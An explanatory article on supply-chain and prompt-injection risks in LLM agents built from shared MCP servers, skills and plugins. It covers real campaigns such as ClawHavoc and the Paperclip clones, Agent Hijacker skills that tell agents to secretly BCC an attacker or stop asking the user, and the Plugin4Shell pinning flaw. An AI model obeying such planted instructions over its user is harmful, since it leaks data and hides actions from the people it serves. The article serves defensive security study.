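# Security and privacy risks of building LLM agents from shared open-source components

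## How agents are assembled from shared components

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running commands, reading files or sending messages. Few developers write all of this software themselves. They download tools, written instructions, models and code libraries published by other people, often strangers, and combine them into an agent that works on someone's real mailbox and files. A component is any reusable part made by someone else.

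Programmers have built on shared packages for decades, and they know that a package can hide malicious code or contain a mistake that an attacker exploits. Agents have both of these risks and a third that older software mostly lacked. A component can change what an agent does just by containing text that the model reads.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, a bookkeeper has an agent that can read her email and the files on her laptop. She asks it to find a supplier's latest invoice, check the amount against the contract in her documents folder, and reply to the supplier.

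The software first assembles one long prompt for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains standing instructions, then a list of tools (each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts), then the conversation so far and the user's new request. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, also adds long-term memory and descriptions of installed extensions.

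The model responds to the prompt with either a reply to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to carry out. Here the first tool call might be a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the software parses the request, runs the search, and appends the result, perhaps the full text of six emails, to the end of the prompt. The software then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which may next request the contract file and then request to send the supplier a reply. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes.

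Each new prompt contains the full previous one, at least until it grows too long and the software condenses it. So a sentence from an email the agent opened at the first step is still in the prompt when the model decides what to send at the last step. Depending on the application and its settings, the bookkeeper may see little of this intermediate text, which can include private data that never appears in the final answer.

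### Where other people's parts enter

The agent reaches her mailbox through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

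The server's authority depends on where it runs. A remote server reaches the mailbox with a credential (a secret, such as a password, API key or access token, that grants access to a service). Official security guidance from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes how tokens end up with far too much access when the agent's software requests every permission that a server lists. A thief who obtains such a token gets all of those permissions. A local server is an ordinary program on the bookkeeper's laptop and runs with the same privileges as the agent application, usually her own. Unless someone confines it to a sandbox (a restricted environment), a local mail server can also open her tax returns. Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

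Installation has been a security risk. A proposal within the Model Context Protocol project warned that one-click installers could run commands on a user's machine before the user saw them. The project's guidance now requires the application to show the exact command and wait for approval.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This should keep a remote mail server from receiving the contract unless the agent sends it. But it doesn't prevent the server from influencing the model, because the server's tool descriptions and results all go into the text that the model reads.

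Suppose the bookkeeper also installs a skill for matching invoices to contracts. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for the agent, named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, the full instructions once it decides to use the skill, and the other files only as needed. The scripts run locally with the user's full privileges (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). The instructions have no privileges of their own and take effect through whatever tools the agent already has. Pirch and colleagues warn against reading the instructions as a fixed procedure, because the model chooses the tool calls as it works. The same skill can lead to different calls in a different context, so someone who approves a skill is not approving a fixed list of actions.

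The standing instructions may also come from a stranger. People share prompts that have worked for them, sometimes as a prompt manifest, which stores the prompt with settings such as which model to use and which address to send requests to. In Codex, for instance, the user can configure the address of the model service. The software sends the whole prompt there, in many set-ups with a credential attached, so whoever operates that address could read the bookkeeper's emails and her contract without access to her laptop.

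Instead of paying for a commercial service, a developer might run a community model, which a third party has modified and published for download. Its files usually include a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. The model doesn't hold passwords or open files itself, but every tool call starts with it, so in practice it can use everything the agent is allowed to do. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) class model poisoning (planting hidden behaviour in a model) as severe but less practical than other attacks, because the attacker needs access to the agent's internals. That ranking fits an outsider who has to break in, but the publisher of a community model already has this access because the agent runs the publisher's files.

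The framework library underlying all of this is the shared code that runs the agent's loop. It assembles the prompt, parses the tool calls, and often holds the credentials for the mailbox and the model service. It therefore runs with all of the agent's permissions, and a flaw in it can expose every agent built on it.

### Why text can have the effect of code

One of the six emails might come from a stranger and include a request for the agent to forward the contract somewhere else. If the model acts on it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the user or operator. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when attackers put such text in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions.

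Earlier systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how the industry stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, with an attacker typing database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database never executes it.

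No such fix exists for language models. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no separate categories for instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

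Developers label the parts of a prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give each label a different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but not a hard security boundary. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggest why. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only what a label does inside the model. The classifiers also responded to style, identifying text that sounded like a user as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was weakest to 70 percent where it was strongest.

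Training helps models resist familiar injection attacks, but it does not guarantee that they will resist others. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. Plain injections on the page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one model, against which they succeeded 26 percent of the time. When the researchers added text in a style that the models treated as more trustworthy, success rose to between 56 and 70 percent. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and later ones may hold up better.

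An agent that uses shared components cannot ignore all instructions in third-party text, because people install these components for the agent to follow their instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, observes that MCP tool descriptions and skills both depend on the agent following the instructions they contain. The paper compares this with a web page that loads scripts from elsewhere. A browser can identify the address a script came from and restrict the script accordingly, but an agent has no dependable way to tell where an instruction in its prompt originated.

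David C therefore prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. On this view, a developer should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use the agent's tools, and should limit what those tools can do with controls outside the model. This seems the right starting point for judging components, and it means the permissions in the bookkeeper's set-up matter more than the wording of any prompt.

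### Sources and kinds of harm

A malicious component is designed by its publisher to do harm. Liu and colleagues describe a real skill that was presented as a calculator but included a script that opened a connection giving an attacker control of the user's machine. A vulnerable component comes from an honest developer who made an exploitable mistake. Such vulnerabilities are common. Pirch and colleagues report more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical.

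Sound components can also be unsafe together. Consider a mail reader, a file reader and a mail sender, all written by careful developers and free of bugs. The mail reader brings a stranger's text into the prompt, the file reader brings in a contract, and the mail sender can send the contract out. The attacker only needs to send an email and does not have to publish a component. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful chains of individually benign actions as a separate class of failure, and notes that a real incident may belong to several classes.

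How a defender can respond depends on the source of the harm. A registry can delete a malicious skill, and a maintainer can patch a vulnerable one. When components are safe individually but harmful in combination, a reviewer who inspects them one at a time will find nothing wrong. The fix is to change which tools run in the same agent loop or what each tool is allowed to do.

The damage takes two forms, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and a hypothetical case from Chen and colleagues contains both. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issue reports on a software project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address, then deletes the project's version history. Sending the credentials is a leak, and deleting the history is an unsafe tool call, an action that the user never wanted and that does damage even if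 no information escapes. The logs contain only ordinary-looking tool calls. The leak in this case happens through a tool call, but a prompt manifest with a hostile address, or a local server that copies files on its own, can leak data without any decision by the model.

### What registries check

Users or agents install most components from a public catalogue called a registry or marketplace. Some registries host the files, while others only link to them. Older registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, added their defences gradually, often after attacks.

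Some defences control who may publish components. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, grades registries by maturity. Help Net Security's *Securing software repositories leads to better OSS security* reports that a registry at the highest level must require multi-factor login for all maintainers and replace long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones. It must also support provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made a component and from what source. OpenSSF's *Principles for Package Repository Security* says this level is aspirational for many smaller registries.

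Other defences check the component's files. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, and Microsoft advises checking the hash of every open-source component used. Hashes also let a developer pin a component to one exact reviewed version, so that the installer rejects anything else. Pinning works for a downloaded skill or package, but it cannot fix the version of a remote MCP server, because the code runs on someone else's machine.

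Even npm is still adding protections. GitHub, which runs it, now scans packages for malware before release, according to its *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Publishers can also require a person to approve each new version before it becomes available. GitHub recommends this for automated releases in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026).

Registries for agent components began with few of these measures. The official MCP Registry is among the more careful. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name, and maintainers can remove malicious entries by hand. But the registry stores only descriptions and links, and it leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse its listings.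 Its maintainers told Socket, a software security company, that they had put off code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first version. Malware scanning at npm may well catch a server that steals passwords, but an attack may consist only of a misleading sentence in a tool description, which scanning is much less certain to catch.

The Agent Skills format requires only a name and a description, and it has no dedicated field for a signature or a hash. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. Both registries had filled their catalogues by crawling public GitHub repositories, and neither vetted the skills it listed. Other marketplaces, including OpenClaw's ClawHub, let publishers offer skills directly to people whose agents already had access to their files, accounts and credentials.

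## Malicious skills on ClawHub and other marketplaces

OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send network requests on its user's machine. VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files, warns in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that a compromise can reach essentially the whole system unless the user confines the agent to a sandbox. The agent's creator, Peter Steinberger, first named it Clawdbot and then briefly Moltbot. The Chinese security company Antiy says in *ClawHavoc* that it thinks the confusion over names helped attackers.

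ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that researchers who looked at the marketplace at the start of February found no sign that anyone scanned the skills, and found their first malicious skill within minutes.

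### The February campaign

Antiy dates the first malicious upload to ClawHub to 27 January 2026. A few others followed, and on 31 January attackers began publishing hundreds more. The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of these to what looked like one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

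The 335 skills all used nearly the same trick. Each came with professional-looking documentation for a useful tool. Under prerequisites, the attackers claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program, which was actually malware. They gave Windows users a download link and macOS users a command to paste into the terminal. The skill folder itself contained almost no code, so when VirusTotal examined a skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine flagged it.

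On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, developers' login keys for other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy found that it also displayed a fake prompt for the user's system password to gain further privileges. OpenSourceMalware identified a closely related sample as a new strain of another stealer, NovaStealer, so the exact family is not quite settled. Windows users got a trojan that could record what they typed.

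Once started, the malware ran as an ordinary program with the permissions of whoever had started it, and it no longer needed the agent. The skill served to make the installation look routine, and an agent with terminal access might even carry out the steps itself.

The disguises suggest that the attackers were mainly after money. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools and 34 posing as bots for trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Others posed as YouTube utilities (57), software updaters (28), and tools for Gmail and other Google office products (17). Another 29 had names that were likely misspellings of ClawHub's command-line tool. Many OpenClaw users were programmers, who would be expected to be wary of running a stranger's program. Antiy argues that people who set up AI tools are so used to installing odd dependencies that one more request doesn't seem suspicious.

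Six skills were not part of the main campaign. Three used much the same approach with a different fake tool. Two were working Polymarket search tools, with hundreds of lines of legitimate code and one line that gave an attacker live control of the machine. The last, rankaj, fetched the weather as advertised, but also read the file where the agent keeps its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. The Polymarket tools and rankaj worked without tricking the user into installing a fake prerequisite, because their own scripts carried out the attack with the user's permissions.

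All of these skills were publicly available, but how much harm they did is much less clear. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads from the most prolific account, and Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from another. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because someone who downloads a skill has not necessarily run the fake helper program.

### One campaign, several accounts

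Koi's report attributes the 335 skills to a single campaign but does not claim that they all came from one publisher. It does not name any publisher or give the number of skills from any one publisher.

Other researchers' findings show that the campaign used more than one account. Koi's campaign list includes the skill polymarket-7ceau, which Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* places under an account named devbd1. The list also includes a skill named clawhub, and Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a user named zaycv published a malicious skill with that name. This second match is weaker because two accounts can use the same name for a skill.

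OpenSourceMalware attributed 354 of the 386 malicious skills it counted to one user, hightower6eu. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from the same user and found all of them malicious. Nobody has established how many people were behind the accounts publishing malicious skills.

Antiy and Koi counted different things, so their totals of 1,184 and 341 malicious skills don't conflict. Koi counted what was on the marketplace at the time of its audit, while Antiy went through the whole upload history to 5 February, including skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 90 percent of them (677 from hightower6eu and 390 from a second user). ClawHub listed 3,498 skills when Antiy published its report, but most of the malicious skills were no longer among them, so it would be wrong to conclude that about a third of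 the listed skills were malicious.

### The marketplace's response

The first clean-up was manual and incomplete. OpenSourceMalware tried several times to reach Steinberger and the marketplace's administrators, but when it last updated its report, most of the skills it had found were still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository. On 3 February the project announced that it had removed these skills. But Snyk found a variant of one removed skill still online with nearly 100 installations, and two days later Antiy could still reach the 60 skills with 14,285 downloads. Steinberger also added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that enough users reported.

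Soon afterwards, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub computes a hash of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no verdict, ClawHub uploads the files for analysis, in which a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, attaches a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scans daily.

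OpenClaw described the arrangement as "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in plain language match no known malware.

### What got through afterwards

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, while the new screening was in place. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes five malicious skills that were still available for download.

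Three of them resembled the February campaign. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for traders, and used the familiar fake prerequisite to install a password stealer on Macs, though the attackers had changed the servers and the malware. The third delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that researchers had publicly identified more than three months earlier. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. That points to a failure to act on a public warning as much as a failure of scanning.

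The other two skills made money through the agent's own actions, so they didn't need to install malware. One, money-radar, posed as an adviser that compared banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time the agent used the skill, the instructions required it to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and then recommend products using the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time after installation by editing the list.

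The harm here is less clear-cut than theft, since referral links are common on comparison websites. But a user who asks her own agent where to open an account expects it to act in her interest, and here a stranger with a financial interest had chosen the answers. Unit 42 also reports that the publisher's server had been involved in earlier attacks.

The instructions in the remaining skill, letssendit, led agents to pay cryptocurrency into a wallet that the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers might mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push the price up, letting the operator sell at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how much money anyone lost. The agents' payments would have looked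 authorised, since each came from an agent that its owner had allowed to handle funds.

Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub added another scan using a tool from NVIDIA. Unit 42 presented the five skills as examples and did not estimate how many other malicious skills were on the marketplace.

Attackers have also kept using fake skills outside ClawHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes research by AIR Security into supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents, published since July, that install a password stealer on Windows. Banning a publisher does little about copies that other people now host. By 26 November the original account was gone, but AIR Security still found the malicious files in 487 public code repositories. Of these, 413 were forks,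 which are copies of a repository under another account, and 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered using a stolen GitHub token. One of the skills was still on skills.sh, another marketplace, where it was listed as passing three security audits.

### A census of two other registries

In January, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and narrowed them down in stages.

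They first searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting credentials or downloading and running code. Because manipulative instructions can be worded in any way, they also had a language model read the text. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4 percent of the skills. A match at this stage is only weak evidence that a skill is malicious, since a legitimate deployment tool may also need to read credentials.

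The researchers ran every candidate skill several times in an isolated container, with different inputs, and recorded its network traffic and file access. They planted fake API keys and login keys in the container, which a legitimate skill would have no need to send elsewhere. They flagged 762 skills for closer review because of behaviour such as sending a planted key out of the container. Two researchers examined each flagged skill independently and confirmed it as malicious only if both were reasonably confident, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were benign tools with alarming functions, such as software for testing a network's defences.

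The figure of 157 is a minimum. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so the test would miss attacks that start later or only after a particular event. Liu and colleagues manually checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About 2 percent were real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold, which would imply roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93 percent contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. The study does not establish how many of those were malicious, but if a large share were, the true total would be in the thousands. Liu and colleagues also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

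Most of the confirmed malicious skills fell into two types, which seldom overlapped. The researchers call the more common type, with 110 skills, Data Thieves. These skills download and run outside code, and they often collect credentials and send them out. They attack the computer, much as ClawHavoc did.

The 16 Agent Hijackers attack through the instructions that the model reads. One email skill instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on outgoing messages and not to mention it. If the bookkeeper had installed this skill, her agent could have copied her correspondence to a stranger from her own mailbox, with no malware on her laptop. A Slack skill banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions, so that it could not check before acting. A person would probably refuse to follow these instructions, but an agent may well comply.

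Eight skills combined both approaches, and the rest fitted neither type. In one of these, the attacker copied a legitimate 484-line presentation skill and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone skimming the copy would be unlikely to notice them.

As on ClawHub, a single actor was the largest source, publishing 85 of the 157 skills (54.1 percent), each impersonating a different brand. The 85 skills shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that credentials would never leave the user's machine, but the installation fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server. These lines made the group fairly easy to recognise once someone had compared the skills.

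The registries removed or delisted all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues take this as independent confirmation of their judgments. The removals seem to be weak evidence, because a registry has little reason to defend a skill that a research team calls malicious. The skills' behaviour in the container and the agreement between the two reviewers are better reasons to trust the result.

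### Why 12 percent and 0.16 percent can both be right

Malicious skills made up 12 percent of ClawHub in Koi's audit, but only 0.16 percent of the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected from other registries. Most of the gap comes from one burst of uploads to a small marketplace. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have counted 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24 percent, which is close to the rate in the other registries. The same 335 skills would have raised the malicious share of Liu and colleagues' larger collection by only about a third of a percentage point.

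Timing also contributed to the high rate, because Koi did its audit just after the mass uploads began, when the attackers' skills were online and the clean-up had barely started. OpenSourceMalware counted only 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, so an audit a few days earlier would have produced a much lower rate.

The two teams also used different standards of proof. Koi examined what a skill's documentation and code would lead to, and followed the links to the malware. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved harmfully in the container. A skill that only asks a person to download something might do nothing there, so their method could miss some ClawHavoc-style skills.

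Other counts of OpenClaw skills fall in between. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills and identified 49 as likely malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Both work out at about 1.9 percent. By 16 February, the number of malicious skills Koi had found had risen to 824, but its rate had fallen to under 8 percent because the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Such percentages therefore need a date and a method beside them. They also don't measure a given user's chance of installing something malicious, which depends on which skills people choose.

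### How new the attacks are

On February 5, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described several more techniques found in OpenClaw skills, including remote control and credential theft, and concluded that they were old techniques delivered in a new form. A larger sample mostly supports that conclusion.

Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, recovering many of the deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers checked each skill by hand. Attackers used a fake prerequisite in 607 of them (86.3 percent), and two accounts had published 81 percent of the sample. The full MalSkillBench collection also contains thousands of skills that the team generated to test scanners, but those are not evidence of what attackers do.

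These methods resemble earlier attacks. Guo and colleagues found that the hidden code in the calculator skill, which secretly opened a connection to an attacker, was functionally identical to code in a malicious PyPI package except for the address it connected to. The fake prerequisites resemble phishing emails that tell employees to install an urgent update. Antiy sees them as a development of ClickFix, a trick that spread widely from 2024, in which attackers persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computers.

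A malicious package usually runs when a programmer installs it or loads it into a program, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task. The attacker can therefore pass off each harmful step as part of the task, such as by presenting the reading of a password file as part of setting up a login.

Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7 percent) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or order of priority among instructions. One publisher described the agent as an autonomous being. A script in the skill rewrote the agent's prompt to say that its purpose was to serve the publisher's project, collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. Another publisher put a mandatory policy at the top of the instructions that limited the agent to one fixed reply and forbade it to explain what it was doing.

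Guo and colleagues also describe project-init, a skill whose setup script changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that every new session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called on the skill again. Their view that this has no counterpart in package malware seems too strong for this case. Malware has long added itself to the list of programs that run when a computer starts, and project-init similarly added a command to the list that runs when an agent starts.

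The claim is more convincing where the harm depends on how the model reads text. An agent may take on a new purpose because a stranger wrote one in a document, which no conventional program would do. The two money-making skills that Unit 42 found are also examples. Biased advice and market manipulation are old frauds, but fraudsters previously had to persuade people one at a time. A publisher who writes the instructions for thousands of agents can skip that step, at least when the agents' owners let them spend money or trust their advice without checking it.

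These attacks may be more common than the 1.7 percent figure suggests. Guo and colleagues started from published reports and then searched for more skills by the same accounts, which favours large campaigns that researchers have already caught. Liu and colleagues did not start from known campaigns, and Agent Hijackers made up 10 percent of the confirmed skills in their sample. The two studies define their categories differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Conventional attacks are the majority in both samples.

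Attacks on the agent can also be harder to clean up. VirusTotal examined a skill named devinism, whose author presented it as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents. Its installer added instructions to the files that define the agent's personality and rules, which OpenClaw reads at the start of every session. Those instructions may remain after a user deletes the skill's folder. If they do, the agent keeps reading them, even though there is no malware or suspicious process left on the machine to detect.

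## Skills, plugins and servers that change after approval

The attackers' skills in the February campaign on ClawHub were harmful when they were published, so a careful enough review could have caught them. But a publisher can also pass review with a harmless component and make it harmful later by changing its files, a web page they refer to, or the program that runs under a server's existing name. The money-radar skill already allowed this kind of change, since its publisher could rewrite the agent's financial advice without touching the installed files.

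### AIR's test with a replaceable web page

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested how far such a skill would get. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and the traces it left on GitHub. Two AIR researchers built a skill, in less than an hour by their own account, that interviewed users about their brand, then designed a web page for them. The skill relied on Stitch, a real Google design tool, which the agent had to set up before the interview by following an online documentation page. The researchers instructed the agent to treat that page as the final authority on the set-up, allowed it to install what it needed, and discouraged it from bothering the user with the details.

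AIR, not Google, controlled the page, whose address contained the name Stitch. After the skill passed its checks, AIR changed the content that agents would find there. The new version only collected the user's email address, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Hoppe points out that each instruction in the skill was good practice on its own. A careful developer might write similar instructions for a new tool whose installation steps keep changing. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer who didn't know where Google hosts Stitch had little reason to question it.

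Every skill scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The scanners were arguably right about the files they examined, because those files did not contain the text that made agents hand over email addresses. AIR also added the skill to an existing public collection on GitHub, where it shared the collection's stars, the bookmarks that many people treat as a sign of quality.

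AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Outsiders can check that the skill existed and what it contained, as Hoppe did, but they have only AIR's word for the number of agents, and AIR sells security products for agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published three months later, says the test "seized control of over 26,000 agents". This goes further than the test, which obtained email addresses. An attacker could have put far more damaging instructions on the same page, but the test did not measure how many agents would have carried them out or how many users would have stopped them.

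The user's only decision was to install the skill. After that, the agent followed the instructions on the page with whatever permissions it already had. Hoppe found the skill's file still available on GitHub in late September.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Criminals used the same delay in July 2026, as Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents. On 2 July, someone using the name karli-paperclip copied the entire public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a very similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel, and one of them already showed 2,264 installs. At that point the skills were still identical to the originals.

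On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. An agent that followed it would download a program from the attacker's server and run it with the user's permissions. The program searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker. That day the skills were on the catalogue's trending list, which showed a total of 46,600 installs for six of them.

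The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Agents normally open a skill's extra files only when they need them, so this would not have looked odd. Some of the skills also referred to one another, so a skill with no harmful text of its own could lead an agent to the guide. In the guide, the attacker described the malicious copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package.

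The attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI. Defenders identified the first, on 13 July, in under two hours and the second, a week later, within one hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. This is only one case, but the attacker used the same server to steal the same kinds of secrets, so the difference in detection time is probably due largely to how many people and tools watch PyPI. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

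By then the skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that figure is a poor estimate of the number of victims. Vercel does not count unique users, and the total combines installs of skills that referred to one another and shared a repository. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the setup guides were still clean. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. But when the researchers ran the skills in a test environment, the attacker's server delivered a working credential stealer.

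TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty names that someone seemed to be reserving for future attacks. Removing a skill from the catalogue does not delete it from the machines of people who have installed it, so they have to delete it themselves.

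Install counts are especially misleading when a component can change. The Paperclip copies began gaining installs while they were harmless, and kept those counts after they became malicious.

### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

The usual defence against a changed component is to pin it to one reviewed version. Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice-matching skill consists of a script that compares the amounts and a file of instructions that send the agent to the publisher's website for current tax rates. A colleague reads both files on Monday, finds nothing wrong, and records a hash of the folder, shortened here to 7c1e.

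On Thursday the publisher adds a line that makes the script upload every contract it reads. This changes the folder's hash, say to 03af. If nobody has pinned the skill and the bookkeeper reinstalls it on Friday, she gets Thursday's version. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls a coding-agent plugin without a pin or hash gets whatever the publisher's main branch contains at that moment.

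With the pin in place, the installer calculates the hash of the downloaded files, gets 03af instead of 7c1e, and refuses to install them. It does this without analyzing what the new line does, so it would also refuse an update that only corrected a spelling mistake or fixed a security flaw. Someone therefore has to review each update and record its hash. Until they do, the bookkeeper keeps the old version and any flaws in it.

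If the publisher leaves the folder alone and instead edits the web page with the tax rates, the folder's hash is still 7c1e, and the installer correctly accepts it. But the next time the agent looks up a tax rate, it also reads a new instruction to email the contracts to a stranger. AIR's test worked this way, and no hash of the skill's files would have prevented the attack.

The colleague could close this gap by copying the tax rates into the folder before calculating the hash, but she would then have to update them by hand. Alternatively, she could prevent the agent from opening outside pages while it uses the skill. Neither measure helps with a remote MCP server, because she cannot pin its code.

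The installer also has to check the files it receives. Suppose it requests version 7c1e from the publisher's repository, and the repository delivers Thursday's folder instead. An installer that calculates the hash will detect the mismatch. Without that check, it will install the altered script and record it as version 7c1e, so the bookkeeper's records will show that she is running the reviewed version.

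### Plugin4Shell

Four widely used coding agents reportedly made this mistake. AIR disclosed the flaw on 17 September 2026 under the name Plugin4Shell and listed Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI as affected. All four can install plugins, which are add-ons that may bundle skills, scripts and connections to MCP servers. A plugin marketplace typically lists the address of each plugin's repository and can pin the plugin to a commit, a saved snapshot of the code with its own 40-character hash.

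Git, the software that manages these repositories, also has branches, which are names that the owner can move from one snapshot to another. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash, and that Git silently uses the branch when a name matches both. A repository's owner could therefore name a branch after the pinned hash and put different code in it. The agent would request the reviewed snapshot, receive the other code, and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this weakness. Constantin describes the fix as a single line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

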